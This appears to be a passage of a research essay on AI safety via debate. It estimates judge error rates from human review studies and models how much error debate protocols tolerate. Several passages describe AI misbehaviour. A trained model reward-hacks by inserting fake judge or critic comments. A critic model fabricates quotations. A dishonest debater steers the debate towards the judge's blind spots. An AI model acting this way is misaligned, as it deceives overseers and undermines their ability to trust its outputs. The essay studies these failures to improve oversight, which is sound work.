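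If a paper has only one error, a referee has a 29% chance of catching it. Accurate verdicts on very bad work are therefore poor evidence that a judge would catch a single mistake. But the 29% may understate what referees can do, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

Referees also seem to check papers less carefully when they like the conclusions. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment that gave more than 200 reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper, each with five planted errors. The methods were identical, but one version reported a positive result and the other found no difference between treatments. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. A debate judge who already believes Alice's conclusion may also check her reasoning less carefully.

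Checkers do somewhat better on errors that nobody planted. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently read 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each, and a senior colleague then checked the reports too. They agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 had been spotted by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. On average, each scientist therefore found about 46% of the known discrepancies, and the true rate is lower if all four people missed some.

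Telling people what to look for seems to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial report used an online tool to assess nine aspects of one. They classified 71% of these aspects correctly (a 29% error rate), compared with 56% for the journals' usual reviewers. The usual reviewers probably hadn't set out to assess those nine aspects, so the comparison overstates the tool's benefit.

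### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are similar to code, and people find errors in them at about the same rate. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives a rate of 50% to 60% for individuals checking spreadsheets, compared with 40% to 60% for individual software inspectors. It also reports that proofreaders catch only about 70% of typing errors that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". This suggests that the rates for code have more to do with how people check things in general than with anything specific to programs.

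Experience with the material doesn't always help people find errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people found 56% of the planted errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that errors planted in experiments should match real errors in frequency and visibility, and that those in earlier spreadsheet experiments didn't.

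### Proofs

Of these tasks, checking whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it is most like a judge's local check. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians read up to eight short arguments in number theory while thinking aloud. They made 225 judgements about single statements. They accepted 122 immediately and 77 after some thought, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6.

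Weber studied how the mathematicians reasoned rather than how often they were wrong. Some of their methods were quite informal. In 19 cases, they accepted a general statement after looking only at examples. One of them had to check that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even number *a*. He tried *a* = 2, got 10, and accepted the statement. It is true, but the same method would lead a judge to accept that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, which holds for every *n* from 0 to 39 and fails at 40.

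In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates six short proofs, three of which contained clear mistakes. According to *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians rejected these three, while the undergraduates rejected them only about half the time. The two groups spent similar time reading, so the mathematicians' advantage came from knowing how to check. Their eyes moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were testing whether each line followed from the last.

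Twelve mathematicians each judged three proofs correctly, for a total of 36 correct judgements. If the judgements were independent, a true miss rate as high as 8% would still produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. The proofs were also only a few lines long, and the mathematicians knew they were supposed to look for mistakes.

Experts' false alarm rate, the share of valid proofs they reject, seems to be below 2% for ordinary proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a survey in which over 98% of mathematicians agreed about three of five proofs. The mathematicians accepted the conventional ones and rejected an argument based only on examples. The false alarm rate may be higher when a proof is poorly presented. One of Weber's eight mathematicians rejected a valid proof because its first three lines were awkward.

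Experts disagree much more about unusual proofs. In the same survey, 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted a visual one. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment split six to six on a proof that left several assumptions unstated. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about a single calculus proof. Some of this disagreement is probably about how much detail a proof needs. A debate about such a proof has no agreed right answer, so it isn't clear what would count as an error by the judge.

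The figures for code therefore apply fairly well to spreadsheets, but are too optimistic for research papers and too pessimistic for experts checking very short arguments. However, everyone in these experiments had to search for the error, even if only through a few lines. The only direct measurement of how often people reject a valid objection or believe a false one seems to come from the programmers in *FindTheFlaws*, who had already worked out the answers themselves.

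### Two ways to accept a false claim

A judge can accept a false claim in two ways, depending on whether Bob points to the flaw. Let *f* again be the chance that he does, *r* the chance that the judge then rejects his valid objection, and *u* the chance that the judge misses a flaw that Bob hasn't pointed out. The miss rate is

*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

For example, suppose that Bob points to 80% of flaws, that the judge wrongly rejects 15% of his valid objections, and that the judge alone misses 45% of the rest. The miss rate is then

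0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.21.

Of every 100 false claims, the judge accepts 12 despite a valid objection and 9 because nobody noticed the flaw. (If Bob misses the real flaw but wins with a bad objection, the judge rejects the false claim by luck, which lowers *u*.)

The 45% in this example is roughly the share of errors people miss when they check code or spreadsheets. It is probably too low, because the flaws that Bob misses tend to be the hard ones. For example, the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested don't seem to have been good at catching what the critics missed.

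The matching formula for true claims uses *g* for the chance that Bob raises a false objection, *h* for the chance that the judge believes it, and *s* for the chance that the judge rejects a true claim without any objection. The judge rejects a true claim because of a false objection with probability *g* × *h*, and the total false alarm rate is

*g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × *s*.

If Bob earns a reward only for winning, he will object every time, so *g* is 1 and the false alarm rate is *h*.

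### How often Bob would find the flaw

The best evidence on *f* comes from AI systems that review research papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, ranging from small numerical slips to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. The best of the twelve systems tested found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Detection rates for three leading models given the same prompt spanned about 50 percentage points.

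In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The other seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. An omission is hard to show in a debate because Bob can't point to a faulty line.

Other tests gave lower figures. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best model, GPT-5, located 39% of errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even with ten guesses per paper. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned 27% of planted logical errors, but it ran on a small model. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues used stronger models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably find more. A Bob trained to find flaws should also do better than a general reviewer. On the other hand, whoever made these errors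 had not been trained to hide them, as Alice might be.

### Filling in the formulas

The table gives low, middle and high values for each input. "Measured" means someone measured the same thing in a similar task, "inferred" means the value comes from a related measurement, and "assumed" means the value is a guess. The last column shows the error rate when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the judge accepts about 32% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones.

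| Input | Low | Middle | High | Error rate at low / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims** | | | | |
| *f*: Bob points to the flaw | 40% (measured) | 70% (measured) | 90% (inferred) | 48% / 21% |
| *r*: judge rejects a valid objection | 5% (inferred) | 15% (assumed) | 40% (inferred) | 25% / 49% |
| *u*: judge misses a flaw nobody points out | 40% (measured) | 70% (measured) | 100% (inferred) | 23% / 41% |
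| **True claims** | | | | |
| *g*: Bob raises a false objection | 5% (measured) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 6% / 15% |
| *h*: judge believes it | 5% (inferred) | 15% (assumed) | 40% (inferred) | 5% / 23% |
| *s*: judge rejects the claim unprompted | 2% (measured) | 5% (assumed) | 12% (measured) | 9% / 14% |

The values for *f* come from *FLAWS*, the best single systems in the two 2026 tests, and Litvak's pooled result. The low values for *r* and *h* are a little below the programmers' 7% and 8% error rates in *FindTheFlaws*, because the mathematicians did better than the programmers on clear mistakes. The high values match the 41% rate of wrong verdicts in the debates about unfamiliar technology. The values for *u* correspond to the usual miss rate for code and spreadsheets, to the journal referees, and to a judge who looks only at what Bob shows them. The low value for *g* comes from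 AI critics who were free to agree with Alice, and the values for *s* come from the proof studies.

The miss rate depends most on how often Bob finds the flaw (*f*), because *f* is so uncertain. The judge's handling of valid objections (*r*) matters nearly as much, and an equal change in *r* has a larger effect. Near the middle values, changing *r* by 10 percentage points moves the miss rate by 7 points, compared with 5.5 for *f* and 3 for *u*. For true claims, the chance that the judge believes a false objection (*h*) matters most. Neither *r* nor *h* has been measured, so the experiment suggested earlier, with programmers and single lines of code, would be especially useful.

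The error fraction ε also depends on the share of claims that are false. With the middle values, ε is about 21% if half of the claims are false and about 12% if a tenth of them are, even though the judge accepts 32% of the false claims in both cases.

### Three kinds of judge

These inputs depend on who judges and what they judge, so the estimates below are ranges. They assume that Bob always objects and that, in the first two cases, he points to 70% to 90% of flaws.

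| Case | Judge rejects a valid objection | Judge accepts a false claim | Judge rejects a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short check by a fresh expert | 5–10% | 15–37% | 5–10% |
| A routine check under workload | 13–25% | 18–48% | 5–25% |
| A whole argument judged by a non-expert | Not measured separately | 30–50% | 30–50% |

A fresh expert who makes a short check sees only the step that Bob disputes, so *u* is 100%. In the best case, the miss rate is

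0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

More than two-thirds of these misses happen because Bob didn't find the flaw. If he always found it, the expert would accept only 5% to 10% of false claims. Narrowing the debate to one step therefore makes the judge's task much easier but leaves the judge almost no chance of noticing a problem elsewhere.

There is no direct evidence of the error rate for a routine check under workload. The best clue is that the radiologists missed 2.5 times as many cancers in their normal work (30%) as in a special session (12%). Multiplying the expert's 5% to 10% by 2.5 gives about 13% to 25%. This comparison mainly captures the effect of errors being rare, so it may not reflect tiredness or time pressure well. The estimate also assumes that the judge misses 70% to 100% of the flaws that Bob doesn't mention. The range for rejecting true claims is a guess, because a hurried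 judge may believe Bob without checking, while a judge who rarely sees errors may want more evidence before siding with him.

The range for non-experts judging whole arguments comes directly from the debate experiments in which judges had no quotations that settled the question, so the formula isn't needed. In those experiments, the honest debater defended an answer known to be right. In real use, Bob has to discover that Alice is wrong before he can argue it, so the miss rate could be higher.

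### What the average hides

The main objection to these figures is that an average can hide questions on which the judge is nearly always wrong. Suppose one judge has a 15% chance of rejecting any valid objection. Another rejects only 5% of valid objections on nine-tenths of questions, but rejects every one on the remaining tenth, perhaps because of a false belief. The second judge's average is 14.5%, so a test that reports only averages would barely distinguish the two. But adding more judges like the second would help much less than adding more like the first, because most of the second judge's errors are systematic, while the first's are random.

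Real detection rates vary about this much. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* cites a study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and half were each found by fewer than 40%. The journal referees found only about a third of the major errors on average, but over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased. Referees were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

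Pooling people's findings also catches fewer errors than it would if each person's misses were independent. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined students' results in every possible group of three and found that a group would correct 81% of the errors on average, close to the 83% that real groups achieved in an earlier study. Three independent inspectors who each found the usual 60% would together find 94%. We would expect this shortfall if some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find.

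Differences in how often people catch each kind of error matter more in debate than in ordinary review, because a dishonest debater may be able to steer the argument towards the questions that judges get wrong. People who plant errors to test judges should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, and look at the lowest rate as well as the average.

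## How much random judge error debate can tolerate

Premise 4 is that the protocol still gives the right result at the error rate that remains. For random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, whether this holds depends mostly on how people use the verdicts. A developer who trains Alice on thousands of verdicts can tolerate a judge who is often wrong, but someone who relies on a single verdict can't, especially if that verdict depends on many separate checks.

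### Rewards from a judge who errs at random

Suppose a debater earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability η, independently each time. A debater who deserves to win earns 1 with probability 1 − η. A debater who deserves to lose earns 1 with probability η. The expected benefit of deserving to win is therefore

(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η.

The benefit is 1 with a perfect judge, 0.6 if η = 0.2, 0.2 if η = 0.4, and zero if η = 0.5, when the judge is in effect tossing a coin. As long as η is below 0.5, the benefit stays positive. A strategy that would win a share *w* of debates before a perfect judge wins η + (1 − 2η)*w* before this one. That share still rises with *w* when η is below 0.5, so the best strategy is the same for both judges.

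Random judge error means that training needs more verdicts. Suppose one strategy would win 55% of debates before a perfect judge and another would win 45%. The table shows how many debates with each strategy are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Judge's random error rate | Better strategy wins | Worse strategy wins | Debates needed with each |
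|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 45% | About 390 |
| 20% | 53% | 47% | About 1,090 |
| 40% | 51% | 49% | About 9,800 |

The number of debates needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it takes 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 as with no judge error, and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. Training has to average out the same noise, even though it doesn't run significance tests.

A small benefit from honesty is also easier to outweigh. Suppose an honest solution takes Alice more words than a bluff, and the developers deduct some reward for length. At η = 0.4, if the extra words lose her more than a fifth of the reward for a win, bluffing becomes the better strategy, even though the judge still favours honesty.

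### Different rates of misses and false alarms

Real judges rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let *m* be the chance that the judge accepts a false claim and *a* the chance that the judge rejects a true one. Alice wins with probability 1 − *a* if her claim is true and *m* if it is false, so the benefit of making a true claim is

*J* = 1 − *m* − *a*.

Statisticians call this Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed its effect on a common training method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, wrong answers eventually die out if *J* is positive, however small, and errors affect only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they used deliberately corrupted rewards to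 train a small language model to write Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as predicted. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) had already derived the same condition, that the two error rates must add to less than 1, for a different training method.

A judge can therefore miss most errors and still be useful for training, as long as false alarms are rare. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a high *J*. The earlier judge who was right 99% of the time but caught only 30% of the rare errors has a *J* of about 0.3, the same as a judge who errs at random 35% of the time.

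*J* is also useful for comparing the rules for combining judges. The single judge who caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected 6.7% of sound work has a *J* of 0.53. If judges err independently, a majority of three such judges raises *J* to 0.64, and rejecting whenever either of two judges objects raises it to 0.71. The two-judge rule therefore gives Alice a stronger incentive, despite its extra false alarms, and needs one fewer judge.

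The error rates estimated in the previous section imply a *J* of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for a fresh expert making a short check, 0.3 to 0.8 for a routine check under workload, and 0 to 0.4 for a non-expert judging a whole argument. If the errors are random, only the last case might leave Alice with no reason to be honest. But Rad and colleagues point out that the error rates can drift as the model changes. If Alice gets better at hiding her mistakes, *m* rises, and *J* may not stay positive.

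### Training with deliberate noise

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. With a set probability, they reversed the test results for every program in a batch of attempts at the same problem. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

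The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training without noise. Reversing up to 20% of batches changed the trained score by no more than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. The drop was clearer at 40%, where about 76% of first attempts passed every test, compared with 81% without noise. These experiments were small, and the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly 3 points.

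A debate judge's errors would probably do more damage than reversing whole batches, because they would occur separately in each debate. When only whole batches are reversed, each batch's ranking of the attempts is either correct or inverted, and over many batches the correct rankings outnumber the inverted ones. Errors on individual attempts scramble the ranking within a batch. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for reversing 10% of batches and 0.884 without noise. They ran this version only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

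*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that noisy data lowered accuracy by 8% to 10%, which seems to contradict these results. But the errors in that data were probably not random. The model earned a much higher average reward on the noisy data than on clean data, which suggests that the wrong labels often matched mistakes it was already making. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, and they say that their experiments don't cover a checker that consistently makes the same mistakes.

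### How a judge can decide a debate from 23 bits

Training averages random judge errors over many debates, but a person who wants to know whether a particular program is safe needs a verdict on that one question. How much random error affects that verdict depends on how many things the judge has to get right.

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict if the honest side plays well. The proof that this number is small uses cross-examination, the protocol from the first section, in which Alice writes out a computation and Bob names one faulty step.

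For example, suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The first step is "1 AND 0", and the second is "the first result OR 0". Both results should be 0, but Alice wants the final answer to be 1. If she writes 1 for the first step, Bob names that step, and the judge sees that 1 AND 0 isn't 1. If she writes 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, Bob names the second. Some step must be wrong, because if every step followed from its inputs, the final answer would be right. She also can't write an honest computation and then claim a different answer, because Bob can point to the last line.

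The judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation of *s* steps. For a million steps, that is 23 bits, 20 of which only identify the step Bob is pointing to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to any problem that debate can settle efficiently. In their version, Alice writes out the judge's reasoning and Bob can challenge a step of it.

They also prove that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by only about 3 bits.

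The theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. Suppose instead that each reading is wrong with some fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of misreading a bit | All 23 right, reading each once | All 23 right, taking a majority of five readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 31% | 97% |
| 10% | 9% | 82% |

A judge with a 10% error rate who reads each of the 23 bits once will almost certainly get at least one wrong. Reading each bit five times takes 115 readings and still leaves an 18% chance of at least one mistake.

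A judge who misreads which step Bob named won't always reach the wrong verdict. If Alice is honest, the misreading does no harm, because whichever step the judge checks is sound. If she is lying, the judge will probably check a sound step and rule in her favour. These errors therefore mostly cause misses.

In practice, Bob could highlight the step on a screen and software could fetch its inputs, so nobody would make a person read the location bit by bit. The person would make only one judgement, about whether the step follows from its inputs. This is the only part of the protocol that resembles the inspection tasks in earlier sections. If the person gets it wrong 10% of the time, the verdict will also be wrong 10% of the time, and using the majority judgement of five independent people would reduce that to about 1%. The effect of human error therefore depends much more on the number of separate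 human judgements than on the number of bits.

This is also a reason to have Alice write in very small steps. Splitting each step into ten adds only 3 or 4 bits to the location, which software can handle, and should make the one human judgement easier. However, Alice then has to write ten times as many steps, and Bob has to check them all.

### When one question takes many debates

Some protocols need many human judgements to settle one question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob can then pick a random subclaim to pursue, or show that the claim is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses.

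In the earlier example about studies of a drug, if Alice's conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable aren't, so checking one of them at random exposes the lie at least one time in four. With three levels of argument like this, a debate over a false conclusion ends on a false subclaim at least one time in 4³ = 64. With a perfect judge, about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching the lie. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better without knowing more about how the person judges.

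The proof treats the person's answers as correct. Suppose that the judge instead misses 15% of false subclaims and rejects 5% of true ones. If Alice's main claim is true, she loses 5% of the debates. If it is false, she may lose only

0.05 + (0.85 − 0.05)/64 = 6.25%.

A single loss no longer shows that Alice is lying, because an honest Alice also loses some debates. Telling an honest Alice from a lying one by their loss rates, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 3,700 debates instead of 190. A judge who would be excellent for training is nearly useless for this test, because most debates end on a true subclaim and the false alarms far outnumber the few real catches.

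### A protocol that allows for human mistakes

Theoretical work on debate usually treats the person's judgement as correct by definition, and so does *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single AI. The model in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes. In it, one AI defends a claim without an opponent, and the person chooses what to check. This is closer to consultancy than to debate, but the arithmetic applies to any series of small human checks.

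For each check, the person who designs the review has to supply two numbers:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass the check if the person carried it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person slips, so the chance that it passes one check is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9, this chance is 0.28. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these chances below a preset limit.

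Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim never exceeds the limit, whatever the AI does. They also prove that if the AI always answers properly, a true claim is accepted with a probability of at least *c* to the power of the number of checks. If the AI sometimes doesn't answer properly, that minimum is also multiplied by the AI's reliability. The table applies both guarantees to the example.

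| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Each extra check gives the person another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If the aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, two checks is the only number guaranteed to work. For more reliable people, a wider range works. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, *c* starts at 0.985 and falls slightly with each check to represent tiredness, and any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets the same targets.

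The rule that one failure is final rejects more true claims than necessary. Suppose a second person repeats every failed check, and the claim loses only if it fails both times. If the two people err independently, the chance of a true claim losing at any one check falls from 10% to 1%. Three checks would then accept at most 4.4% of false claims and at least 97% of true ones, which is better on both counts than two checks without a second opinion.

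Rechecking doesn't help much if each check has little chance of finding the flaw. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one, a person who tests a requirement at random has only a 1% chance of picking it. With *c* = 0.9, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, and by then a perfect schedule could be almost certain to have failed a check by mistake. If four-fifths of the person's questions follow up the AI's answers instead of testing requirements at random, the number rises to 1,663, because those questions don't count in the proof. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far better. In a debate, Bob would look for the broken requirement instead.

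### When several small checks beat one large one

Zhang and colleagues also compare a series of small checks with one large check that takes the same total effort. Their example is a claim about the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. For the large check, the person multiplies the tables in full, which exposes any mistake in the claim if they do it correctly. For each small check, the person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and sees whether the results match. A wrong answer fails this test at least half the time.

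| | One full multiplication | Five small checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Right answer accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |

Only the small checks are sure to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones. They do better because the person is more likely to do each one correctly, and because a wrong answer has to pass all five. But a right answer has to pass all five too, so the person must do each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the large one. Splitting the work therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier.

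The 93.8% comes from a formula in which reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls with the amount a person has to keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula and its values for illustration and didn't measure anyone. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, people doing it would accept at most 3.4% of wrong answers and at least 96.6% of right ones. That would meet both targets and accept a larger share of right answers than the small checks do. Nobody has tested whether people are as reliable at small checks as the example requires.

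People's average success rate wouldn't be enough to determine *c* either, because the guarantee requires a rate that holds at every point in the conversation, even if the AI gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which AI models played both roles, without any fixed checks or acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, one verifier accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones without any change, which gives a *J* of about 0.52. On a harder set of questions, the same verifier accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, which gives a *J* of about −0.07, although the difference from zero could easily be chance. If Alice trained on verdicts like those on the harder set, she would have little or no reason to prefer right answers.

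### Training debaters against an imperfect judge

Debate can be much more accurate than its judge. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, a judge identified handwritten digits from six pixels with 59.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose which pixels to show, with the dishonest one committed in advance to a false answer. But the judge saw only pixels, and the debaters couldn't flatter it or invent evidence.

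In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate where the debaters could use words and had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems and didn't change during training.

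In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique that the judge read before deciding. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Training never used the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure what Alice had learned.

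Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task. Alice learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

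With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the 2 points, because nobody could tell when to stop training the baseline on a task without known answers.

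This experiment also shows the limits of averaging. The baseline used eight verdicts per solution too, which removes much of the judge's random error, but Alice still learned to fool the judge. Most of the harm must have come from mistakes the judge made repeatedly. Bob helped by pointing out the flaws in a particular solution, which extra verdicts from the same judge can't do.

Making the material easier to check wasn't enough without an opponent. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, with no Bob, her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect the format hindered her reasoning. This is a reason not to rely on premise 3 alone, since the steps were small but nobody told the judge which one to examine.

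The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to fool this judge faster than the normal one, and a critique from Bob helped less. Adding a rebuttal from Alice brought her accuracy almost back to the level it reached in debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found much the same with models that hadn't trained on debate. Rebuttals may be most useful when the judge is poor.

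This comparison warrants caution because it rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of their examples trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge in the same number of steps. This could explain part of debate's stability, though not its higher peak. The judge was also an AI with a similar design to the debaters, and a human judge might have quite different weaknesses.

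Bob's behaviour is a more serious concern. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, as his instructions told him to, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. He also often made up quotations when the judge was weakened.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is acceptable up to a point in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. They compare Bob to a lawyer who has to make the strongest possible case whatever the facts. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob may lie as long as Alice learns to be right. By the formula for *J*, this works if Bob's objections reduce misses by more than they increase false alarms.

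In early experiments, Bob's critiques had no length limit, and he learned that the judge favoured long ones. He won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right, and her accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have stopped him from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

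## Errors that a dishonest debater can steer towards

Random errors average out because nobody can predict them. Systematic errors recur in the same places, so a debater who knows those places can steer the debate towards them. Whether premise 4 holds for systematic errors therefore depends on more than the judge's average error rate.

In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, developers found the discount bug 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last. If a programmer makes a bug like this by accident, and it is equally likely to be in either file, reviewers will find it a little under half the time. An AI that had learned where reviewers look least would always put the bug in the last file, and the same reviewers would find it only 36% of the time.

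### One sound line or many

Suppose every debate ends with one small question for the judge, and the judge gets 10% of these questions wrong (ε = 0.1). Both debaters know which questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge would answer them the same way if asked again. Each debater has two options on each turn, and a perfect judge would always rule for the honest debater.

If only one of the honest debater's options is sound on each turn, the honest debater has no real choice. The dishonest debater's *k* turns can then lead to any of 2^*k* endings, and one misjudged ending is enough to win. The chance that there is at least one is

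1 − 0.9^(2^*k*).

If both of the honest debater's options are always sound, the honest debater can steer as well. Consider one pair of moves, honest then dishonest. After the honest move, the dishonest debater wins if the judge is wrong about either of the two remaining endings, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)², or 19%. The honest debater loses only if this is true of both options, so the dishonest debater wins with a probability of

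(1 − (1 − ε)²)²,

or 3.6%. For a longer debate, we apply the formula again with the result in place of ε.

| Turns for each debater | Dishonest side wins, one sound option per turn | Dishonest side wins, both options sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 97% | Almost never |

The same judge will therefore be wrong nearly every time or right nearly every time, depending on how many sound lines of argument support the truth. The error rate that debate can tolerate also depends on that number.

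When both options are sound, the dishonest side's chances shrink with each turn if ε is below about 0.38 and grow if it is above that. Judges were wrong about 42% of the time in the main debate condition of the experiment on unfamiliar technology. If people were wrong that often about the final question, the dishonest side would win about 70% of debates with five turns each, even against an honest debater with no unsound options.

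Most arguments must lie between these extremes. Suppose the honest debater has two sound options on a random subset of its turns and one on the rest. With ε = 0.1, longer debates favour the honest side only if it has two sound options on more than about 58% of its turns.

Real debaters also have far more than two options. If they have ten on each turn, and all of the honest side's options are sound, the limit on ε falls from 38% to about 16%. This is within the range estimated earlier for how often a judge under workload would reject a valid objection. If the honest debater moves second in each pair, the limit with two options rises from 38% to 62%. Giving the honest side the last word would therefore help, but the organisers don't know which side is honest.

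In the binary search debate, Bob's only sound argument might be about the addition on line 6. If the judge wrongly believes that these variables can hold numbers of any size, Bob loses. But he could also run the program on a list of two billion entries and show the judge the crash, which the judge can assess correctly even while mistaken about the addition.

### When mistakes come in clusters

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, meaning that an error about one ending doesn't make an error about another more likely. Real systematic errors probably cluster, because one false belief affects every question that depends on it.

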